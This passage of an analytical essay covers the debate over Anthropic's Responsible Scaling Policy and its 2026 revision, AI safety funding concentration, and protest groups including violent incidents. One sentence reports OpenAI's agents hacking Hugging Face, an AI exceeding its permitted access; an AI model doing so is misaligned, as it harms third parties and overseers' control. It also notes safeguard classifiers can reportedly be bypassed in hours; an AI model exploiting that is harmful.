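Simeon Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards at European and international bodies, so he had a professional stake in an alternative to RSPs. He compared them with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation. Under that standard, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, looks for everything that might go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each possibility is, and then acts to reduce the risk. Anthropic had instead started with a few dangerous abilities and had not said how likely a catastrophe would be once a model had them.

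Campos used nuclear power to show why this mattered. American regulators require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. The forecasters and AI safety researchers around him whom he asked put the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction at well above 1 per cent, and in some cases at 5 per cent. These were informal guesses from a small circle, but Anthropic had published no figure of its own. Campos admitted that specialists in other industries considered the ISO standards weak too.

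Campos was especially critical of what he called the "white knight clause". METR's general proposal allowed a company to continue, in some circumstances, if less careful rivals were creating unacceptable risks, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Campos thought this would make the commitments ineffective, because every AI company believes the world is better off if it leads. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. He also told Karnofsky that a compromise that included only people less worried than Karnofsky was hardly robust. Karnofsky replied that, as things stood, compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

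Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour were harsher in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They accused many people in AI safety of publicly promoting RSPs to look reasonable while privately believing that all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop. They counted hiding a belief as lying if it predictably misled people, and they singled out Christiano for his silence.

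They also thought this behaviour undermined their campaign. When they asked for a halt, people told them they were a minority even within AI safety, and that experts had found an acceptable way to continue. If that is accurate, RSPs and the campaign for a halt interfered with each other, whatever anyone's motives were.

Commenters objected to the word "lying". One compared RSP supporters to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass, and who isn't being dishonest unless they deny wanting $20. Another doubted that most people at Open Philanthropy or in AI companies' safety teams privately wanted a halt, and worried that Leahy and Alfour would treat real disagreement as dishonesty.

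Christiano and Karnofsky both published their views that autumn. Christiano wrote that a lasting, global and properly enforced pause would reduce the risk more than RSPs would, though it would be costly and hard to achieve. He also conceded that "responsible scaling" might be the wrong name, since a private company that causes a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not being responsible. These statements largely answer the charge of concealment against both men, but they don't show whether other supporters were equally open. Nor do they answer the charge of interference, because an official who had heard only the phrase "responsible scaling" would not have known about Christiano's reservations.

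### ControlAI at Bletchley Park

Leahy and Alfour's side also took the argument to the British government. ControlAI began in October 2023, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and campaigned to stop the summit from endorsing RSPs. It hired a truck with "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" written on the back. The truck circled Parliament Square, playing a video in which Christiano gave his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

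ControlAI's website did not at first name the people behind the campaign. An employee of Christiano's organisation publicly asked Leahy and Alfour whether they were involved. Press reports confirmed that Leahy was, and the website then named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. The anonymity was awkward given an essay's demand for honesty from everyone else. People also disagreed about whether quoting Christiano on the truck amounted to an attack on him. The quotation seems to have been accurate, but a passer-by could easily have concluded that he opposed RSPs, which he had helped to invent.

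*Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reported a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 74 per cent of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities and 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

ControlAI claims in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that it reversed an endorsement of scaling policies and kept them out of the summit's communiqué. It adds that even the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked. ControlAI may well have made the phrase embarrassing, but it is less clear that it changed anyone's policy. The British government had been promoting "responsible capability scaling", a nearly identical idea, and Anthropic thanked the government in its statement for doing so. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* records that governments, companies, academics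 and civil society attended, and many of them could have influenced what the communiqué left out.

The campaign clearly did not stop companies from adopting the policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic began to loosen the RSP well before 2026. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It also widened the emergency clause to let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below. Yet the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models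 without adequate safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs from the original in four main ways:

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead; delay only in certain competitive situations |
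| Safeguards for much stronger models | Binding, once Anthropic had defined them | Mostly recommendations to the industry |
| Danger from rivals' models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Can help to justify going ahead, with approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Public reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

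Anthropic will delay a highly capable model in two narrow competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it can't yet match them. If only one competitor has better protection, Anthropic will try to match it at a similar cost, but won't necessarily delay.

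Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it will grade its own progress, but it isn't obliged to stop anything if it misses a goal. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one and omits important information from its published version.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, and because some of the safeguards needed for stronger models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It also cited a conclusion by the research organisation RAND that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. In the policy, Anthropic added that if one company paused while others continued, those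 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The tests had also turned out less informative than Anthropic had hoped. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. This was a serious problem for the original plan, which relied on the tests giving a clear warning that would persuade other companies and governments to act.

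Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, its staff would be under enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. He also said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals for RSPs. He wanted them to push companies to improve their safeguards, to try out rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

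Financial pressure on companies is a good reason not to let them judge their own tests, but a weaker reason to reject pauses, since an outside body with no money at stake could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for one. Anthropic itself says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably to have third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

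Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, so it technically broke no rule. Many people had understood the commitment differently, partly because of what Anthropic's staff told them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He quoted Hubinger's 2023 reply to a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger had pointed to the commitment in bold type and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy".

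After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, and that he had not promised they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the quotation was a poor example, but agreed that many staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He said this deserved criticism.

Leahy and Alfour had accused RSP supporters of hiding how much they wanted a halt. There turned out to be better evidence that Anthropic's staff had overstated how firmly the company had promised to halt. This overstatement mattered to people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or to accept its continued scaling as a fair compromise.

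In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He also thanked the company for admitting this before the promises came due, since breaking them silently would have been worse. He noted that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had said it would. Habryka, for example, thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company responsible for having made it.

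Williams and Freund of GovAI, whose researchers advise companies on such policies, were more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They disliked the change at first, especially the loss of the pause commitment, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered more information instead, and they preferred the last option.

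They still thought Anthropic could have promised more with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also complained that it would largely be "grading its own homework", and feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Chris Painter of METR liked the reports too, but worried that without a threshold to trigger a halt, danger might rise gradually without anyone becoming alarmed.

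The argument about trust also affects how critics should treat companies that make promises. Karnofsky complained that people treated any loosening of an RSP as dishonourable, and said he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy if he had expected this. Mowshowitz replied that the prospect of public anger had given the commitments their force. That prospect both discourages ambitious promises and helps enforce them, but critics can reduce this conflict by comparing companies. In 2023 a commenter who had helped to draft the tests asked critics of a company's RSP to add that companies without one were worse. Otherwise, the commenter feared, companies would learn to say as little as possible about safety. In 2026 one of Mowshowitz's readers similarly complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously.

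### Which predictions held

The critics were right about the main promise. Campos had predicted that companies would not adopt ambitious RSPs unless governments forced them to, and that a clause about reckless rivals would undo the commitments. Anthropic widened that clause a year later, and then gave its competitors' behaviour as the main reason for abandoning the commitment. Habryka had told Anthropic employees that they would never achieve the security against state hackers that the higher levels seemed to require, and that the company would change the requirement before having to meet it. He set up a prediction market after Hubinger said there was a substantial chance that the RSP would one day force a pause. By April 2026, traders put the chance at about zero.

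Eliezer Yudkowsky also claimed to have been right, and asked people to remember that he had called the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong reasonably asked where he had said so in advance. Yudkowsky had been pessimistic about AI companies in general, but that deserves less credit than a recorded forecast of the policy's specific weak point.

The early steps of Hubinger's forecast came true. By 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and noted that these had served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws require developers of the most powerful models to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which supports Christiano's view that RSPs would make regulation easier. But according to Karnofsky, regulators have not come close to requiring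 a pause under any conditions, and Hubinger's plan relied on that requirement to make companies stop. A reviewer of Hubinger's essay wrote in early 2025 that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", although RSPs enforced by international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

ControlAI's claim that RSPs would let companies scale "without limits or guardrails" was too strong. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like the RSP, because the work required many busy departments to cooperate. Version 3.0 of the RSP keeps these safeguards.

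It is harder to say how much the classifiers protect anyone. Habryka estimated that someone could get round the safeguards of practically any model with about ten hours' work, which would barely delay a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. He said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Karnofsky himself was unsure whether the classifiers had been worth all the effort. They show that a public promise can change what a company does when the goal is achievable and requires only a modest sacrifice, but they are little evidence of what happens when keeping the promise would mean falling behind competitors.

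### Whether a pause campaign would have done better

The failure of RSPs doesn't show that safety groups would have succeeded by campaigning for a pause instead, especially since both strategies faced the same obstacles. Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected competitors to keep going and saw little interest in regulation from governments. A legal pause would have solved the problem of competition by applying to every company, but it would have needed far more political support than a law requiring companies to publish their plans. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause half a year before the first RSP, but neither companies nor governments imposed one.

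Critics can answer that RSPs came at the worst possible time. Karnofsky agrees that the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their best in late 2023, soon after prominent scientists began warning the public. If officials relaxed because companies seemed to have a plan, RSPs may have wasted the best opportunity for a pause. ControlAI's poll suggests the public might have supported stricter action, though people who endorse a ban in a survey may not care enough to make politicians pass one.

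A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what each side would have to establish. Suppose that a global pause would have prevented catastrophe, and that RSPs reduced the chance of a pause from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The remaining risk would then rise from 95 to 97 per cent of the original, before subtracting whatever the policies and the laws based on them prevented. RSPs would have done more good than harm if they removed more than about 2 per cent of that remaining risk, since 0.97 × 0.98 is roughly 0.95; otherwise, Leahy and Alfour were right to oppose them.

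Nobody has measured either effect. The most useful evidence would come from officials who considered a halt in 2023, particularly their notes from the time. If many of them rejected it because companies had RSPs, the charge that RSPs interfered with the pause campaign would be much stronger. RSPs probably did the campaign little harm if officials rejected a halt because they feared losing to China or didn't believe the warnings.

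The end of the pause commitment may help that campaign. Karnofsky expected some regulators to dismiss Anthropic's recommendations to the industry as empty talk, but thought others might conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies. Anthropic now says openly that any single developer can do only so much to make the whole industry safe, and campaigners who want a pause by law can quote this to explain why a voluntary one was not enough.

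## One dominant funder and the groups it does not fund

Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked when he argued for RSPs, was already by far the largest funder of AI safety. One critic later complained that its leaders had steered much of the field's talent towards RSPs and model testing because they trusted the companies too much. The leaders' opinions mattered more than those of a small charity would have, because Open Philanthropy had enough money to determine who could afford to work on what.

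### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still gives far more than anyone else. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. These are its figures in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
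| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Both percentages are rough, because the list counts some money twice where Coefficient funds other organisations on it, and leaves out most spending by governments and AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which covers a slightly different range of work, reports $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on the way in 2026, including $352 million in August.

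The other funders are less separate from Coefficient than the table suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute money from one donor, Jaan Tallinn. In 2026, $29 million of the $63 million in the fund's main round came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also provides most of Coefficient's money. Coefficient's judgement also affects money it doesn't control. In one call for proposals, Open Philanthropy told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists might fund the strongest proposals.

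Relying on one funder protects the field from harmful projects that other funders might back, but leaves it exposed to that funder's own blind spots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any funder has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a project. A single funder would then reject 20 per cent of good projects and fund 20 per cent of harmful ones. With five funders who judge independently, a good project would go without money only if all five rejected it, which would happen about once in 3,000 cases. But because of the unilateralist's curse, a harmful project would need only one of the five to approve it, so it would get money 67 per cent of the time.

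Very few people make these judgements. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker is expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One new employee could therefore direct more money in a year than the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

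Critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture", but funding may not be the original cause. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute this criticism partly to the influence of the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that grew around MIRI and the LessWrong forum. By 2024, some rationalists were complaining that the largest funder had turned away from them.

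### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new causes in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one area of its work.

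Good Ventures said it had stretched itself too thin, because engaging with each sub-cause took a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take up some of them.

The announcement did not name the sub-causes. People who knew some of the grantees listed the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates, including farmed shrimp. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that Good Ventures did not plan to fund research on digital minds, which concerns whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. His staff had been interested in starting such research.

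Habryka, whose charity Lightcone runs LessWrong, thought the announcement was misleading. He said Good Ventures had in practice blacklisted certain ideas and associations, so a group could lose support for one project because of another. Moskovitz's account partly supports this. He said he had first tried to be more selective, but initial impressions of a grant had not reliably predicted the outcomes he disliked, so he had needed to act more broadly.

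Habryka estimated that Good Ventures grants about $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy, so 5 per cent would be $30 million, which can be most of the money in a small field. In a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone at the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that the invertebrate and wild animal grants had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had agreed to sustain the group's insect work through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The writer also guessed that the group had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience.

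One commenter compared the withdrawal to a mass layoff, in which workers need more notice than usual because so many people are looking for similar jobs at once. He did not think that past grants oblige a funder to keep paying, but he thought a funder that has encouraged groups to depend on it should withdraw slowly, particularly when its reasons have little to do with the quality of their work.

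Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that the foundation was again open to funding work on digital minds. The foundation would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on the long-term future, case by case. The update did not mention invertebrates or wild animals. Open Philanthropy did not think the update changed much in practice, since Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors who could pay for such projects.

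### The critics' case

Habryka's complaint extended beyond the sub-causes. He wrote that he could not think of anyone he credited with creating or shaping AI safety or the rationalist community who could still get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they considered most important. His examples included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andrew Critch. In his view, the funder now preferred people who would not say anything strange or embarrass it. He said it never stated this as a rule, so groups had to infer it as their grants shrank.

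He called parts of this speculative and corrected some of it. He thought Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman could probably still get grants, and he acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had directly or indirectly funded almost everyone on his list in 2022. He guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research would be refused if it applied. In 2026, Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

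Moskovitz's money has also started to reach some of these people by another route. In July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, in which part-time evaluators, including Habryka and Yudkowsky, advise several donors on grants. Moskovitz is one of the donors, with a tentative contribution of about $5 million to the first round. That is small compared with Coefficient's budget, but hard to reconcile with a lasting blacklist.

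Habryka also pointed out that METR and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, had tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. They therefore took a large share of what other donors gave, which left less for groups that Open Philanthropy had refused.

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan criticises Open Philanthropy, which fits Alfour's broader complaint that AI policy groups are too cautious about warning politicians of extinction. If the main funder rewards that caution, groups may stay cautious even when their staff would rather be blunt. This is plausible, but showing it would require examples of groups that changed their message to win or keep a grant.

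Neutral judges of these disputes are hard to find. Habryka's charity had lost Open Philanthropy's support, and Transformer, which reported ControlAI's criticism, disclosed that Coefficient was its main funder.

### The funder's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled grants for AI governance and policy, answered some of the criticism in November 2024. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he wrote that the organisation had limited money, staff and knowledge, and declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of hostility. By 2026 staff time had become the main limit, and Coefficient expected to keep refusing even good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

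The sharpest exchange was about party politics. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He thought this encouraged AI policy to become partisan. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said the limits were much narrower than Habryka claimed. His team recommended such work to other donors. He said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for it, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good enough projects.

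Habryka replied that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its earlier choices. Both could be right, because if capable conservatives expect a refusal, they will not found organisations or apply, and the funder will truthfully report that it sees few good proposals. The number and quality of applications since Good Ventures relaxed its limits in 2025 would be useful evidence, but neither side has published this information.

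Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much Good Ventures' preferences mattered. Habryka estimated that it supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser said was untrue. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 per cent above the year before, and that over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous amount. These figures suggest that other donors probably supplied roughly 10 to 15 per cent in 2024, so on a simple count Habryka's figure was too high. But he excluded money that those donors would have given anyway, an amount nobody can look up. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that she had always hoped the organisation would serve a wider set of donors.

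Moskovitz gave a more personal defence. He said that controversial grants used up his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, which were scarcer for him than money. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, in unrelated work. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz, and a public clarification did little to help. For the same reason, he doubted that he could escape blame by giving an independent body a large sum to distribute as it liked. He became frustrated when people reduced this to a concern about public relations.

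He also wanted to believe in what he paid for. After long thought, he still wasn't convinced that money for insects would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over. He didn't owe anyone a grant, because a donor has no duty to fund work that he considers harmful or less useful than the alternatives.

A dominant funder owes people clear information about what it will not fund. One commenter thought it unfair to criticise donors for refusing work that conflicts with their values, but said people choosing careers need to know which subjects the largest funder has ruled out. Some might decide to earn money and fund the neglected work themselves. Moskovitz was reluctant to explain specific decisions because critics used the details against him, and he said, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." He could have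 published a list of excluded subjects without defending each choice. That would still have drawn some criticism, but grantees and other donors would not have had to piece the list together from rumours.

### Refusals, warnings and conditions

A funder can hold a group back by declining to fund it, advising others not to fund it, or attaching conditions to a grant. These are morally quite different, though people often call all of them "blocking" the group.

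A funder that declines to support a group isn't opposing it, because the group is still free to persuade someone else, even if the funder's size makes that difficult. Withdrawing support isn't opposition either, but an abrupt withdrawal can do more damage than a refusal, because the group may have hired staff or given up other income expecting support. A funder that withdraws should therefore give notice and perhaps a final grant.

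A funder opposes a group if it volunteers advice to other donors against funding the group in order to stop its work. A commenter on Habryka's criticisms claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers, on the grounds that the people involved were too inexperienced. He named no cases, and he thought the practice had become less severe and might sometimes have prevented harm. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to one or two right-of-centre projects that later found funding. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had simply thought the projects were poor opportunities.

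A funder can fairly give an honest opinion to a donor who asks for one, as long as it would be willing to defend that opinion to the group itself. Without such advice, donors could not learn from one another's mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to organise this kind of advice in 2026 by asking nine outside organisations for a positive opinion, a negative opinion or an abstention on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel had no formal power, although the fund's earlier messages had wrongly suggested that it could veto grants. Manifund names only four of the nine, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, which both work in the field themselves. If applicants do not know who objected or why, they cannot correct a mistake or point out a rivalry.

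Conditions are harder to judge. A funder that pays for a study of model security can reasonably insist that the money be spent on model security. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a group gets $7 million of its $10 million budget from one funder and spends $500,000 of that on a project the funder has come to dislike. If the funder only stops paying for the project, the group needs to find $500,000 elsewhere to keep it. If the funder refuses to support any group that runs the project, the group needs to find $7 million, 14 times as much.

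The second kind of condition is opposition to the project, because the funder is using the rest of its grant to stop work that others might have paid for. Habryka accused Good Ventures of doing this. He predicted, for example, that AI Impacts, a research group, might lose its funding because it wanted to think about AI sentience. A funder may sometimes be right to impose such a condition. If a grantee's other staff were encouraging violence, few people would expect a donor to keep paying for its office. But the funder then needs evidence that the other work does harm, whereas an ordinary refusal requires only a belief that the money would do more good elsewhere.

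### Donations from AI company staff

More donors would reduce dependence on one funder, but many of the likely new ones owe their wealth to AI companies. Berger told Semafor that AI wealth would soon add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. According to The Next Web, this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. The figure covers giving to every cause, and Coefficient itself says it is unclear how much money will arrive or when. Manifund's bulletin doesn't list recipients of donations by Anthropic's staff or give a total, so the public evidence doesn't support claims that these donors already control the field's finances.

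The Next Web worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices, and gives Redwood Research as an example. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Redwood was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in for the investigation after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood depends heavily on funding from Coefficient, which hopes to advise more donors with AI fortunes. Nobody has shown that this affected the investigation.

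A fall in share prices could shrink an investigator's budget regardless of its findings, and donors who own shares might dislike a finding that threatens their wealth. The second problem predates any stock market listing, since both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic. Tallinn has defended investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that prominent founders would raise the money anyway, and that his donations grow when AI advances quickly, which is when the world needs them most. This approach works less well if an accident causes share prices to crash, because investigators would then lose money when they had the most to investigate.

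Some organisations have set rules to limit conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation, like METR, takes no money from major AI companies or their staff. Coefficient adopted a narrower rule in October 2026. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. The rule does not prevent donors who hold AI shares from influencing Coefficient's grants.

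The OpenAI Foundation, potentially the second-largest funder in 2026, is tied even more closely to one company because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients or a way for AI safety groups to apply.

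## Protesters and negotiators: whether radical tactics help or harm moderates

A group's prospects depend on its reputation as well as its funding, and other groups can change that reputation unintentionally. When a protester chains the doors of an AI company shut, officials may think worse of everyone who warns about AI, or they may see the people who politely ask for audits as more reasonable by comparison. The influence of a movement's radical members on support for its moderate ones is called the radical flank effect, and it can raise or lower that support.

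### Stop AI, PauseAI and ControlAI

All three groups think AI companies are racing towards something that could kill everyone. They differ in their demands, and even more in what they are willing to do to achieve them.

| | Stop AI | PauseAI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A permanent ban on AI development | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems | A prohibition on superintelligence |
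| Tactics | Blockades and sit-ins | Small legal protests, petitions, letters | Briefings for lawmakers, advertising |
| Breaking the law | Accepts it if nonviolent | Forbids it | Does not hold demonstrations |
| Attitude to other safety groups | Openly hostile | Grew out of the field; its US leader is increasingly critical | Works with politicians but attacks the main funder |

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two of its early supporters, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), "I kicked them out." Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024.

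Reichstadter had learned his tactics in other movements. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes his two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami and the 28 hours he spent on top of a Washington bridge to protest against a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. In September 2025 he sat outside Anthropic's headquarters and lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. The press covered the strike, but Anthropic did not respond.

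On 22 February 2025, in Stop AI's best-known blockade, members padlocked a chain across OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told the protesters they could keep protesting from the pavement, but they refused to move. One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, argued in court that the danger from AI had made her actions necessary. A jury rejected this defence in June 2026, and in August she began a seven-day jail term. According to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*, she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

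Stop AI has been nearly as confrontational towards people who share its fears. Transformer reports that a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, and that the group criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky on social media. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, was one of the group's most prominent supporters. Earlier in 2025 Torres had warned that people in AI safety might start talking about targeted killings.

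### The lockdown and the attack on Altman's home

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because someone linked to Stop AI might want to hurt them. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people".

In a statement the same day, Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group condemned him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. It described itself as "deeply committed to nonviolence", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*.

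PauseAI US stressed its commitment to nonviolence and the law, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. But PauseAI had co-organised a protest in 2024 with the man accused of making the threats. The statement can still be true if the protest came before the split, but mentioning the protest would have made it more convincing.

Little more became known in the following months. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so the allegations against him remain untested. Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025.

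A more serious incident followed at about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who allegedly also tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had published essays warning that AI would cause human extinction.

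According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after being told it would. Both protest groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

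Some critics blamed the wider movement anyway. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas had consequences, as Fortune (2026) reported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk could radicalise anxious young people even if nobody called for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar argument after the lockdown. But Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was too easy to confuse people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology.

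Weiss-Blatt may be right that such warnings can push a vulnerable person towards violence. That is a reason to deliver them carefully, but it does not affect whether they are true. Not all the violence comes from people who fear extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The note left behind read "No Data Centers", according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026).

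### Contrast and association

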